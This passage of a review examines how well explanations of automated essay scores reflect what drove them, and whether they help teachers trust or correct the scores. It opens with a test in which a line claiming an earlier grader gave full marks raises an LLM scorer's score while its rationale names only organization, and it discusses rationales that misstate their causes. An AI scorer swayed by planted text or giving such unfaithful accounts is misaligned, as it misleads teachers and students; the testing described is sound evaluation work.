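A developer could test whether an essay scorer's rationales leave out something that affected the score. The developer would score an essay on school hours, add a line at the top saying that an earlier grader gave it full marks, and score it again. If the score rises from 4 to 5 and the new rationale mentions only the essay's organization, the rationale has left out the cause of the change.

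The position of the rationale also matters, because an LLM writes one token at a time and each token depends on the text before it. A rationale can influence the score only if it comes first, and even then the LLM might have given the same score without it. According to *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Lanham and colleagues devised tests for this, including one that cuts the reasoning short to see whether the answer is already settled. If it is, the rest of the reasoning made no difference to the answer.

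Huang and colleagues add a reason to doubt rationales that comment on each trait separately. Pushing a model's activity along its directions for grammar, vocabulary, cohesion, spelling and task relevance raised the score by 0.17 to 0.36 points on average, and the direction for spelling and punctuation had the strongest effect. Pushing it along the direction for argument relevance, which was among the most distinct from the others, had no detectable effect. Such a model might write a sensible comment about an argument's relevance even if that relevance hardly affected its score. These were again small base models whose scores agreed only modestly with human scores, and larger scorers may behave differently.

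Anyone can check an LLM's priorities without using its rationales by relating its scores to measured features of the essays. The earlier comparison of an LLM with human raters on Chinese high-school students' English essays did this with 16 features. The LLM's preference for polished language was strongest in high-scoring essays, and complex vocabulary offset grammar and spelling errors in its scores. A rationale with praise for the vocabulary and criticism of the grammar could sound balanced but leave the teacher unaware of this trade-off.

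### Rationales with evidence from the essay

An LLM's rationale is easier to check when the model is asked to quote the essay. *Toward Subtrait-Level Model Explainability in Automated Writing Evaluation* (Andrade-Lotero, Becker and colleagues, 2025), a study for the testing company Pearson, broke two broad traits into eight subtraits, such as cohesion, the concluding statement, and the use of facts and quotations. GPT-4o mini scored each subtrait and extracted the passages that supported its decision. Four experts did the same by hand, so each of the 225 middle-school responses had two human readings.

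Agreement was modest, with QWK ranging from 0.38 to 0.68 between experts and from 0.28 to 0.49 between the LLM and the experts, depending on the subtrait. The responses came from 45 prompts, and the scoring tool didn't show the experts the prompt, which probably made their task harder. The LLM's repeated scores differed by less than 0.3 points on average, but it avoided the ends of the 0–3 scale. For cohesion, it almost never gave a 0 or a 3 to responses that deserved one.

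Andrade-Lotero and colleagues also compared the passages that the expert and the LLM marked in examples where both had given the same score. The LLM generally marked too much. For cohesion, the expert marked individual transition words, while the LLM marked the whole sentences that contained them. For a response without a conclusion, the expert marked nothing and the LLM marked the text of every paragraph. Specialist vocabulary was an exception, where the LLM marked single words and the expert marked a sentence.

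A quoted passage lets a teacher verify that the essay contains the evidence, which an unsupported statement does not. If the rationale says that the conclusion restates the thesis and quotes the conclusion, the teacher can quickly check the claim. But an accurate quotation may have had no effect on the score, and marking every paragraph doesn't show the teacher where to look. Deleting the quoted passages and rescoring the essay would test whether they affected the score, as it did for the transcripts.

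### Scorers that are readable by design

Kim and colleagues, who argue for scorers of this kind, set four requirements. The explanation must accurately reflect how the score was computed, the features must be identifiable elements of the student's work, the reasoning must consist of well-defined steps, and a person must be able to take over any step. Rationales fail the first requirement, and feature importance fails at least one of the others.

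Their own scorer, AnalyticScore, grades answers of one to five sentences in three phases:

1. An LLM goes through students' answers to a question and lists up to 15 statements that an answer might contain.
2. For each new answer, an LLM labels every statement 2 if the answer clearly contains it, 1 if it contains part of it, and 0 if it doesn't.
3. A weighted sum turns the labels into a score.

If $w_{i,\ell}$ is the weight for giving statement $i$ the label $\ell$, the total is

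$$\eta = \sum_i w_{i,\ell_i},$$

and the score depends on which of several fixed thresholds $\eta$ has passed. Suppose three statements apply to a question and the thresholds for 1, 2 and 3 points are 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0. An answer gets label 2 on the first statement (weight 1.2), label 1 on the second (0.4) and label 0 on the third (0). The total is 1.6, for a score of 1. A teacher who thinks that the answer fully makes the second statement can change that label to 2. If its weight is 1.0, the total becomes 2.2 and the score rises to 2.

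AnalyticScore still uses an LLM, and nobody can see how the LLM chose a label. Kim and colleagues have it reason in writing before it chooses, then discard the reasoning because they don't count it as an explanation. They care that a person can check each label against the student's answer and replace it. Seven people with teaching experience labelled a sample by hand, and the labels from a small LLM trained for this task agreed with their majority vote, with QWK values of 0.90, 0.72 and 0.81 in three subject areas. Agreement was much weaker on the middle label, which is for partial matches.

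Readability cost some accuracy. These are the average QWK values on ten questions from a public set of short answers by American students:

| Scorer | Science | Informational reading | Literary reading | All ten questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two human raters | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Best opaque model (fine-tuned Llama with the rubric) | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| AnalyticScore | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
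| GPT-4.1 with scored examples | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.63 |

AnalyticScore beat an LLM that scored the answers directly, so a school that would otherwise prompt an LLM might lose nothing by choosing AnalyticScore. It fell short of the best opaque model by 0.06 overall and by more in reading. It does best where a good answer consists of known facts.

Essays are a harder case because an argument for a later school day could succeed with points that no earlier student had made, and a list of statements doesn't show how well the writer connects them. Chaudhary, Zhao and colleagues use broader units in their essay scorer, EssayCBM, which first scores eight concepts, such as thesis clarity and use of evidence. A small network then computes the grade from those eight scores alone. An instructor can change a concept score and see the new grade immediately. Chaudhary and colleagues report that EssayCBM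 matches black-box scoring.

Teachers can't easily check such broad concepts. Whether an answer mentions that koalas eat eucalyptus is nearly a matter of fact, but whether thesis clarity deserves a 3 or a 4 is the kind of judgment that needed explaining. The eight scores also come from a shared transformer, so if it mixes its concepts as Huang and colleagues' models mixed their traits, the "thesis clarity" score could partly measure spelling.

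Some test companies accept a partial solution. According to Huang and colleagues, the Duolingo English Test divides writing ability into parts, and an LLM's rating can affect the total score only through the part it belongs to. The rating stays opaque, but the company can measure and limit its influence.

### The case for explaining afterwards

Hemenway and Wolfe don't discuss these designs, but their argument for surrogates can serve as a reply. They use a surrogate to describe which observable qualities of writing go with high scores, not to show how DeBERTa produces them. The description is credible only to the extent that the surrogate reproduces those scores, but it is enough to find things worth investigating. Agreement with human raters did not suggest a problem with the Conventions scorers, while the surrogate results gave developers a specific question to follow up.

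Explaining scores afterwards also works on scorers already in use, and it doesn't restrict how developers build new ones. If an opaque scorer is more accurate, students may be better off with it and an explanation that is right about most of its behavior than with a fully readable scorer that makes more mistakes.

This reply is convincing for a test developer looking for faults across thousands of essays, but much weaker for a student who wants to contest one score. With AnalyticScore, the student can point to a wrong label, and correcting it produces a new score. If a teacher corrects the sentence count or vocabulary measure in a surrogate forest, DeBERTa's score stays the same, and someone would have to grade the essay again.

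## Whether explanations raise teachers' trust

Teachers who can't redo a scorer's calculation have to take its scores partly on trust, and developers often hope that explanations will increase that trust. Utrecht University's *Automated scoring systems for open-ended questions in Dutch education*, for example, describes a project that applied SHAP to Dutch exam writing, and suggests that explanations could have this effect. No published study seems to have shown teachers SHAP or LIME output for an essay score and measured their trust. The nearest evidence comes from teachers who saw written explanations of essay scores, or explanations of short-answer scores and teaching recommendations.

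### What trust ratings miss

In *What Explains Teachers' Trust in AI in Education Across Six Countries?*, Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues write that teachers accept vulnerability when they adopt educational AI. A teacher who passes on a machine's score is vulnerable in this sense because they have to answer for it if it is wrong.

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. Teachers might rate statements such as "I can rely on this system's scores" from 1 to 5, and the researchers average the ratings. Many researchers also ask whether teachers would use the system, which they call acceptance or intention to use. Intention to use can differ from trust. A teacher may trust a scorer but refuse to use it because they see grading as part of their job, or distrust it and use it anyway to save time.

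Neither measure shows whether the scorer deserves the trust, because an explanation that made every scorer look reliable would raise the ratings of bad scorers as well as good ones.

People can also find an explanation helpful when it has made their predictions worse. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024) reports an experiment in which participants predicted the verdicts of a program that detects machine-written text, saw explanations of its verdicts, and then made more predictions. Participants rated LIME the most useful of the three methods tested, but those who saw its explanations predicted 13% worse afterward. SHAP got lower ratings and made no significant difference to accuracy. The experiment didn't involve teachers or essay grading, but its result is a good reason not to treat a high rating as evidence of understanding.

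Another problem is that any official-looking text may raise trust. In *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, Ooge, Kato and Verbert studied adolescents' trust in recommended exercises and advised researchers to include a placebo explanation, one that reveals almost nothing about the system. Suppose average trust in an essay scorer is 3.2 out of 5 with no explanation, 3.7 with the sentence "Our algorithm carefully analyzed this essay", and 3.8 with a SHAP chart. Without the placebo, researchers would credit SHAP with a gain of 0.6 points, although only 0.1 of it came from the chart's content.

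### Which explanations teachers prefer

In *The Impact of Explainable AI on Teachers' Trust and Acceptance of AI* (2025), 41 practicing chemistry teachers judged recommendations from educational software. Each teacher saw several kinds of explanation, so differences between the kinds can't come from differences between groups of teachers. Teachers who found the explanations easier to understand also trusted the software more and were more willing to accept its recommendations. Explanations based on the subject matter were easier to understand than those based on data.

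The researchers propose that explanations raise trust by improving understanding. The correlation is consistent with this, but it would also appear if teachers who already trusted the software judged its explanations more favorably. Teachers' educational philosophy and the prospect of less work also influenced whether they adopted the software.

Recommendations also carry less risk than scores, because a teacher can ignore a poor recommendation with little harm, while a wrong score may stay on a student's record. If the preference for subject matter does apply to essays, though, SHAP charts are at a disadvantage because they describe data rather than writing. A chart might show "similarity of first and last paragraphs: −0.2" for the same weakness that a comment on the writing would describe as "The conclusion never returns to the opening claim."

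According to *Explainable Automatic Grading with Neural Additive Models* (2024), Schlippe and colleagues surveyed more than 70 educators about explanations for short-answer grading. Most preferred seeing how a student's answer matched a model answer to seeing important words highlighted. An essay on school hours has no model answer, so sample essays at each score level might be the closest substitute.

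*When AI explains in natural language* (Li, Shan and Raković, 2025) compared highlights with explanations in ordinary sentences. Educators were much more satisfied with the sentences and more willing to use them. LIME's results for text are usually displayed as word highlights, so this study is probably the best available hint of how teachers would react to LIME. But a preference for written explanations doesn't show that they accurately reflect how the scorer reached its score.

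### Seven teaching assistants and an explained essay scorer

In *The X-AIssessment Assistant* (2026), Keulemans, Meller and colleagues asked seven educational sciences teaching assistants who grade essays to try a prototype that scores essays and explains the scores. The essays were short university assignments arguing for and against a statement about teaching. GPT-4o scored each rubric criterion separately and wrote a short justification. The screen also showed a graph of how certain each score was, links to course materials, and a report on how well machine scores had matched human scores in earlier years. The teaching assistants had to accept or edit every score. The prototype wasn't fully operational, but GPT-4o had generated the scores and justifications it showed.

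Three of the seven said the tool would save time on language and on APA style, a set of rules for citing sources. One said of these criteria, "You can almost blindly accept it." They thought content needed human judgment, and kept this view even after the researchers told them that, according to the quality report, the machine agreed with human graders less on language than on content.

The assistants may have had a reason for this. Agreement with humans isn't the same as accuracy, and human graders may overlook language errors that software catches. A wrong score for citation style also does less harm than a wrong score for the argument. But three people in a group discussion can't show how common the view is, and Hemenway and Wolfe's results for Conventions indicate that a score labelled "language" may depend on something else.

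Keulemans and colleagues connect the result to earlier work by Hall and colleagues, who found that instructors tended to trust AI to check for plagiarism and count words but doubted it on criteria that require interpretation. Teachers seem to already have an idea of what computers are good at, and a report about one scorer may not change it.

Explanations also don't resolve every objection. Two of the assistants described grading as a core duty of teachers. Some valued being able to change the machine's scores, while others felt the system limited their autonomy even so. One wanted the teacher to score before the AI, and Keulemans and colleagues suggest letting users hide the machine's score. The group was more open to using the tool for practice work than for final grades, and five of the seven suggested adding feedback for students.

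### Trust in colleagues and trust in algorithms

In a study by de Schipper (2026), seven Dutch biology teachers scored short answers in a prototype called CheckMate. Four used a version that grouped similar answers, highlighted words and suggested whether an answer was correct. The other three used a plain version and saw the extra functions afterwards.

CheckMate bases each suggestion on similar answers that the teacher and others have already scored. A teacher who clicks on a suggestion sees those answers and their scores, so the explanation shows what the suggestion depends on. The highlights, by contrast, marked words that the researchers considered important, plus related words, and didn't show what had produced the suggestion.

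In the interviews, the teachers had little to say about the highlights, even when de Schipper asked. They talked far more about seeing how other teachers had scored similar answers. These are the numbers of remarks about trust and distrust in the seven interviews:

| Object of the remark | Trust | Distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment | 7 | 1 |
| Teachers in own school | 7 | 0 |
| Teachers in other schools | 9 | 8 |
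| The algorithm | 5 | 5 |
| The test's content or computers | 0 | 6 |

Of the 48 remarks, 32 concerned teachers' judgment and only 10 concerned the algorithm. These counts are a rough measure, since one talkative teacher can add many remarks, but these teachers seem to have trusted suggestions partly because of the colleagues behind them. A SHAP chart doesn't draw on colleagues' judgment, so teachers would need some other reason to trust it.

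In an experiment in *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), learning science experts read explanations from either human teaching assistants or models. They trusted the teaching assistants' reasoning more, even when the models gave exactly the same reasoning. The more two models' explanations differed, the less the experts trusted the models, but their trust in the teaching assistants did not change.

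This could be a problem for a school that shows teachers both SHAP and LIME, because the two often disagree. The educators interviewed for *Trusting the Explainers* saw conflicting output from both. That study is the closest to a test of these methods on teachers, but the output explained predictions of students' success in a course, not essay scores. A teacher who sees conflicting explanations has less reason to rely on either, so some loss of trust would be reasonable.

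### Reading time and mental load

Four of the seven teaching assistants in Keulemans and colleagues' study worried that the tool would add to their workload. Each justification was short, but together they took too long to read. The group agreed that nobody would adopt a tool that was slower than grading by hand.

Earlier in the project, eight experts in educational technology saw a version with only the written justifications and asked for information about certainty and past performance too. The researchers added both, but this conflicted with the assistants' wish for less to read.

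If a rubric has six criteria and each justification is 60 words long, a teacher has 360 words of justification to read per essay, which takes a minute and a half at 240 words a minute. For 100 essays, that is two and a half hours, on top of the time needed to read the essays and check whether the justifications are right.

De Schipper reports a Dutch survey of 360 secondary-school teachers in which 79% said scoring was taxing because it took too much time or they didn't have enough time. Only 4% said it was taxing because they doubted their own scores. A tool that gives these teachers more certainty but also more to read therefore addresses a problem that few of them report.

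Explanations can also increase mental load and may discourage teachers from using the explanation features at all, according to Keulemans and colleagues' summary of de Groot's 2025 master's thesis at Radboud University. De Groot studied this using CheckMate, which handles answers of up to a few sentences. Van Haastrecht, de Groot and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence for educational measurement*, call CheckMate's current functions "practically useless" for essays and other long answers. Explaining an essay score would probably add more load, because teachers would have more text to compare with the explanation.

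Teachers' estimates of time saved also need checking. The biology teachers believed that CheckMate's extra functions would save them time. According to the program's logs, teachers with these functions spent an average of 4.1 seconds on each test answer that de Schipper had added for comparison, and teachers without them spent 4.4. This difference is small compared with the variation between answers (standard deviations of 4.4 and 8.0 seconds). All seven teachers normally scored mostly on paper, so much of the saving they expected may have come from scoring on a computer rather than from the suggestions or highlights.

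Keulemans and colleagues recommend that future studies of essay scoring measure mental load directly, as researchers in other fields already have. *Impact of explainable AI on cognitive load* (Herm, 2023) tested 271 prospective physicians, and *Using explainable AI to unravel classroom dialogue analysis* (Wang, Bian and Chen, 2024) examined teachers' mental load alongside trust and acceptance.

### Students' trust in their own scores

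Students differ from teachers because their own work is being scored. In *The Effects of Explanations in Automated Essay Scoring Systems on Student Trust* (2023), Conijn, Kahr and Snijders gave students either a written account of how the scorer works in general, a statement of its accuracy, or no explanation. Neither explanation changed students' trust or motivation. The grade itself had a large influence, especially the gap between the grade students expected and the one they received.

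*The Effects of SHAP Mechanism Disclosure on Trust in LLM Scoring*, a poster at the 2026 meeting of the American Educational Research Association (AERA), reports by contrast that disclosing the SHAP mechanism to learners significantly increased their stated trust in an LLM's essay scores. The effect didn't depend on learners' computational thinking, roughly the ability to break a problem into steps a computer could follow, though trust was highest among those with a moderate level of this skill. The published abstract gives no sample size or effect size, so the increase could be large or too small to matter in a classroom.

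Whether transparency appears to raise trust can also depend on which question researchers ask. Orgill (2026) tested transparency in software that grades open-ended answers. Students who saw the transparent version thought the grader was more accurate, but they were no more willing to have it grade them on a test. Students in this study trusted automated graders more than those in earlier research did, which may have left less room for transparency to raise their trust.

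Reading about automated grading in general may also improve attitudes. In a bachelor's thesis, Scheepstra had some students read an educational article about AI assessment and others a neutral one. Those who read about AI assessment were more positive, averaging 4.60 compared with 3.70. The size of the effect is unclear, because the thesis's significance test and confidence interval fit a difference of about 0.55 points, not the 0.90 between the averages.

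As with teachers, presentation affects how students rate an explanation. In *iLLuMinaTE* (2024), students strongly preferred explanations written according to theories of how people explain things over the direct output of LIME and two other methods. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated one written version 4.18 for usefulness and the direct output 3.59. The explanations were for predictions of whether students would pass a course, not for essay scores.

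### Why the student studies disagree

Conijn and colleagues' null result and the AERA poster's positive one don't directly contradict each other, because the students received different information. A general description or an accuracy figure contains nothing specific to a student's own essay. SHAP can help explain an individual essay's score, but learning how SHAP works isn't the same as seeing that explanation. The name of a technical method may also impress people who don't understand it. A placebo group reading an equally technical but uninformative text would help test this.

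Students' reactions to their grades could also hide a real effect of explanations on trust. Suppose every student expects an 8 out of 10. Half get an 8 and rate their trust in the scorer at 4 out of 5, while the other half get a 5 and rate it at 2. If an explanation raises everyone's rating by 0.2 points, a researcher who ignores the grades would need about 390 students with explanations and 390 without for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Comparing only students whose grades were equally surprising would make the same effect much easier to detect. Asking about trust before students learn their grades would also help, but it would measure their trust before any of them had received a disappointing grade.

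Teachers don't receive a grade, but they may react similarly to the gap between the machine's score and their own. The biology teachers liked suggestions that confirmed their judgment, and talked of distrusting the algorithm when they were sure of a score and the suggestion was the opposite. A study of teachers' trust should therefore record each teacher's score before revealing the machine's. Otherwise, an explanation might seem to build trust when the machine had just agreed with the teacher more often.

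## Whether explanations help teachers correct wrong scores

No published experiment seems to have tested whether SHAP or LIME explanations help teachers correct wrong essay scores. To test this, researchers would need to know which machine scores are wrong and record what teachers do with them. The closest evidence comes from studies where teachers reviewed wrong scores without explanations, and from studies where people judged short texts with explanations.

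### Measuring reliance

Researchers usually report over-reliance and under-reliance as rates:

$$\text{over-reliance} = \frac{\text{wrong machine scores accepted}}{\text{all wrong machine scores}}, \qquad \text{under-reliance} = \frac{\text{right machine scores rejected}}{\text{all right machine scores}}.$$

Suppose a machine scores 100 essays and gets 70 right. One teacher reviews the scores alone, and a similar teacher reviews them with explanations:

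| | Scores only | Scores and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trust, out of 5 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| Right scores rejected | 14 of 70 (20%) | 7 of 70 (10%) |
| Wrong scores accepted | 12 of 30 (40%) | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| Sound decisions | 74 | 72 |

The second teacher trusts the machine more and rejects half as many right scores, but makes fewer sound decisions overall.

Whether this happens depends on how accurate the machine is. If it is right for a share $p$ of essays, and $U$ and $O$ are the rates of under-reliance and over-reliance, then

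$$\text{share of sound decisions} = p(1-U) + (1-p)(1-O).$$

Explanations make decisions worse if the rise in $O$ divided by the fall in $U$ exceeds $p/(1-p)$. In the example, the first ratio is 30/10, or 3, and the second is 70/30, or about 2.3, so the explanations make decisions worse. If the machine were right 90% of the time, the second ratio would be 9, and the same explanations would improve decisions. Explanations that simply persuade people therefore do the most harm when the scorer is inaccurate.

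These rates can also overstate how many mistakes the machine causes, because accepting a wrong score from it counts as over-reliance even if the teacher would have given the same score alone. Researchers can correct for this by including a group that never sees the machine's scores, or by recording each teacher's own score before showing the machine's.

Recording only whether a teacher accepts or rejects an essay score misses partial corrections. A teacher who changes a 3 to a 4 when the essay deserves a 5 has corrected half of the error. Measuring how far the final score is from the right one captures this.

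### Greek teachers and a wrong 5 out of 10

*Why do experts miss AI’s errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) used that measure in an experiment with 1,339 Greek teachers. The teachers didn't grade essays or see an explanation of the score.

Each teacher saw one student's answers to a five-part exercise in a subject such as mathematics or Ancient Greek, with a list showing which parts were right and a suggested score of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw work with four right answers, which deserved an 8, and others saw work with one, which deserved a 2, so the suggested score was either too harsh or too lenient. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the 5 came from a colleague or from an AI system. Teachers then gave their own score.

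The table shows the average distance between the teachers' scores and the fair score:

| Suggested score | Credited to a colleague | Credited to AI | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the suggestion was too harsh, the remaining error was 22% larger if teachers thought the suggestion came from AI. This figure adjusts for differences between the teachers, such as their subject, age and experience. The raw averages differ by about 14%.

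When the suggested score was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. But the interval is wide enough to include an effect larger than the one for harsh scores, so this isn't good evidence that the label has no effect. A combined analysis did find that the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient scores.

Teachers weren't better at correcting lenient scores overall. An unchanged 5 would have been 3 points off in either case, and the average remaining error was larger for lenient scores under both labels. Some teachers may have been reluctant to give a 2 or may not have valued all five parts equally. The main results held when the researchers moved the fair score up or down by a point.

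The experiment shows how much the AI label added to the suggested 5's influence on teachers, but not how much the 5 influenced them on its own, because no group scored the work without a suggestion.

The reason for the AI effect is less clear. Teachers rated the source of the 5 on qualities such as ability and responsibility only after scoring, so they may have been justifying what they had already done. In separate analyses, perceived ability accounted for about 73% of the effect on harsh scores and perceived responsibility for about 47%, but these percentages overlap. The paper also attributes the effect to teachers seeing the AI as more able, yet reports elsewhere that they rated human graders as more able in both cases.

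The title of Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* is misleading. Teachers left more of the AI's harsh error in place, but that isn't the same as trusting it more. When asked whether they were willing to let AI grade, they averaged −1.03 on a scale from −5 to +5, so a questionnaire about trust would probably not have revealed that they left its errors in place.

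The effect was significant among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or were confident with technology, but not among their counterparts. Monash University describes younger, more educated and more confident teachers as the least likely to challenge a harsh AI score. The paper is more cautious because the intervals for some groups overlap.

These teachers had a list that made the error easy to find. Essays don't come with such a list, and a teacher could reasonably give the same essay a 3 or a 4. Goulas and colleagues point out that this ambiguity might make teachers rely more on AI or judge more independently.

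### What changes when people see an explanation

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested explanations on a simpler task. They asked 95 people to decide whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective, for example because it recognized effort instead of just saying "good job". The participants were 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding study participants.

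Everyone judged 20 responses under each of five conditions. In one condition they had no AI help. In the others they saw GPT-4's verdict alone, with highlighted words, with written reasoning, or with both. The researchers arranged for the AI to be right on 16 of every 20 responses. These are the averages for all 95 participants:

| Help | Correct decisions | Wrong when the AI was wrong | Wrong when the AI was right |
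|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 53% | 24% |
| AI verdict | 72% | 71% | 17% |
| Verdict and highlighting | 73% | 72% | 15% |
| Verdict and reasoning | 74% | 77% | 14% |
| Verdict, highlighting and reasoning | 75% | 78% | 12% |

The last two columns show over-reliance and under-reliance, except in the first row, where participants had no AI. Those participants still made mistakes on 53% of the cases the AI got wrong. Most of the 71% in the second row therefore reflects how hard those cases were, and only about 18 percentage points come from seeing the AI's wrong verdict.

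Written reasoning significantly increased over-reliance and reduced under-reliance. Highlighting had no significant effect on either. Overall, people were more accurate with AI help than without it, but neither kind of explanation made them significantly more accurate than the verdict alone. Even in the best condition, people were less accurate than the AI, which was right 80% of the time.

Participants also took longer when they saw explanations. Tutors spent 5.9 seconds on each response with the verdict alone and 10.3 to 11.9 seconds with explanations. The other participants' times rose from 6.9 seconds to between 11.9 and 12.6. The proportional increase would probably be smaller for essays, which take much longer to read than a sentence or two of praise.

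Written reasoning raised over-reliance by about 7 percentage points and lowered under-reliance by about 3, compared with the verdict alone. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, decisions get worse only if over-reliance rises more than four times as much as under-reliance falls. The observed changes would make decisions worse with a scorer that was right less than about two-thirds of the time. Kumar and Boulanger's Style scorer matched the human score exactly only about half the time, although most of its errors were just one point.

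The trained tutors accepted fewer of the AI's wrong verdicts than the Prolific participants did, but rejected more of its right ones. Chen and colleagues describe this as a difference between experts and novices. But the tutors were 22 years old on average and no more accurate than the Prolific participants when working without AI, so the difference may reflect confidence more than skill. The AI was right on the first five responses in every condition, which probably encouraged people to rely on it.

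These results don't rule out an advantage for SHAP. An explanation can help people catch an error only if it looks different when the score is wrong. A faithful attribution might look different if, for instance, it shows that length drove the score. An LLM, however, can justify a wrong score as easily as a right one. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment outside education in which causal explanations helped people notice when an AI was unreliable. But an attribution can look reasonable even when the score is wrong, and teachers may not know which attributions are suspicious.

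A study by Li, Shan and Raković compared educators who were given no AI support, highlighted words, or explanations in ordinary sentences. According to Claire Labs' summary, *The impact of GenAI explanations on educators’ grading and feedback practices*, the written explanations significantly improved educators' feedback compared with the other two conditions, but did not significantly improve the accuracy of their grades. Educators who had used AI explanations also worked more effectively on later tasks without them, though it isn't known whether this lasts.

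The summary gives no sample size or effect size, so the lack of a significant effect on accuracy could mean that the effect was small or that the study couldn't detect it. Explanations can still improve feedback without making grades more accurate. For example, a sentence about an essay's weak conclusion can help a teacher write a useful comment even if the score beside it is wrong.

A larger trial, *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025), could settle some of this. Its registry entry describes a plan to compare three groups of about 500 teachers each. One group would see no AI suggestion, one would see an AI score, and one would see the same score with a one-sentence rationale and information about the task and rubric. Some of the AI scores would be wrong, so the researchers could measure whether teachers accepted the right ones and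 rejected the wrong ones. The entry lists no results. Because the third group gets both the rationale and the task and rubric information, the trial couldn't show which of them made the difference.

In another registered trial, *Teacher Biases and AI* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali, 2026), 3,000 teachers are to mark real student work. A third would work without AI, a third would use an ordinary chatbot, and a third would use an assistant designed to be either fair or harsh. Its registry entry has no results either.

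### Scoring essays with AI help

Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring*, studied people scoring actual essays. Ten trainee teachers and five experienced English teachers scored 50 English essays by Chinese high-school students. They then saw an AI system's score, its confidence and a written explanation, and could change their own scores. The table shows agreement with the official scores:

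| Scorer | QWK alone | QWK after seeing the AI's output |
|---|---|---|
| Trainees | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Experienced teachers | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| AI system | 0.73 | – |

The trainees improved significantly, but would have done better on average by copying the AI's scores. The experienced teachers did better than the AI, which suggests that they contributed something beyond its scores. However, their improvement wasn't significant, and with only five of them, the experiment could have been too small to detect a real one.

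Some of the improvement may come from everyone looking at the essays a second time, since no group did so without AI help. Xiao and colleagues showed the score, confidence and explanation together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The experienced teachers rated the confidence figures 4.8 out of 5 for helpfulness and the explanations 4.7, but how people rate an explanation doesn't reliably show whether it helped.

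The paper's biggest gap here is that it doesn't report over-reliance. Agreement could rise overall even if some teachers replaced right scores with wrong ones because of the AI. Xiao and colleagues say future experiments are needed to find out when unreliable feedback misleads teachers. They could begin with the scores they already have, by counting how often teachers moved toward the AI's score when it was closer to the official score than their own, and how often they did so when it was further away.

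*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) studied eleven teaching assistants in a real course who used a system called FeedbackWriter on 1,366 economics essays by 354 students. For each rubric item, such as explaining that buyers and sellers share the burden of a tax, the system highlighted relevant sentences, assessed whether the essay met the requirement, and drafted a comment. The assistants could change any of this, and the boxes for the score and final comment stayed empty until they filled them in.

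The researchers randomly assigned students to receive feedback written with or without these suggestions, then switched the groups for the second assignment. Students whose assistants had AI help wrote revisions that were half a standard deviation better, but they scored no differently on a later test of the material. The assistants said the suggestions helped them find errors they had overlooked and that the AI's mistakes were easy to correct.

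This is good evidence that rubric-based suggestions can improve feedback. It doesn't show that they help people correct wrong scores, because the trial measured students' revisions and included no deliberate scoring errors. The rubric also covered knowledge of economics, which is easier to check against a sentence in the essay than a quality such as style.

Teachers may also pass on AI output without changing it. In *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback*, Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) examined 1,349 AI-written comments on short answers. The 117 teachers in the study could edit the comments before sending them. They left 77.8% unchanged, and about half the teachers never edited any. The most active tenth of teachers edited about two-thirds or more of theirs.

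A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that the teachers relied too much on the AI. They marked each answer as correct, partly correct or incorrect before the AI wrote its comment, and many of the comments may have been fine. Borchers and colleagues didn't measure how many contained errors. Still, given these figures, a school can't assume a teacher has improved AI output just because the software allows edits.

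### What European law expects of teachers

European law relies on people to oversee AI in education, but there is limited evidence that teachers can catch scoring errors. The EU's AI Act classifies systems for evaluating learning outcomes as high-risk, which would normally include essay scorers. Abu-Rasheed and Roddeck describe automated grading as one of the highest-risk uses of AI in education.

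Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, and override them. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Under Article 26, organizations that use a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them, including the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

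The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as education. Schools should check the current dates before treating these duties as binding.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. A final exam grade that decides university admission is more likely to have such effects than a score on a practice essay. The article allows exceptions, for example with explicit consent, but people must then usually be able to get a human to intervene and to contest the decision.

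The word "solely" makes the teacher's role important, because approving every machine score without considering it may not count as meaningful human involvement. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A similar argument could apply to a school that almost always adopts a machine's score, though the ruling wasn't about education.

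In case C-203/22, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court ruled in February 2025 that she was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. It suggested that explaining how different personal data would have changed the result could be sufficient.

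An explanation could show a student how the score would have changed if, for example, the essay had contained fewer spelling errors. Changing the essay and scoring it again would provide this information, but SHAP values and an LLM's rationale don't reliably do so.

### Which review procedures have evidence behind them

**Having the teacher score first** should prevent the machine's score from influencing the teacher's initial judgment, but there is little evidence that it improves final decisions. Wang, Ni and colleagues, in *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration in Education*, had 59 trainee teachers predict students' final grades from information such as earlier grades and absences. Half saw the AI's prediction before making their own, and half saw it after. The two groups' errors didn't differ significantly, and those who predicted first were less confident in their final answers.

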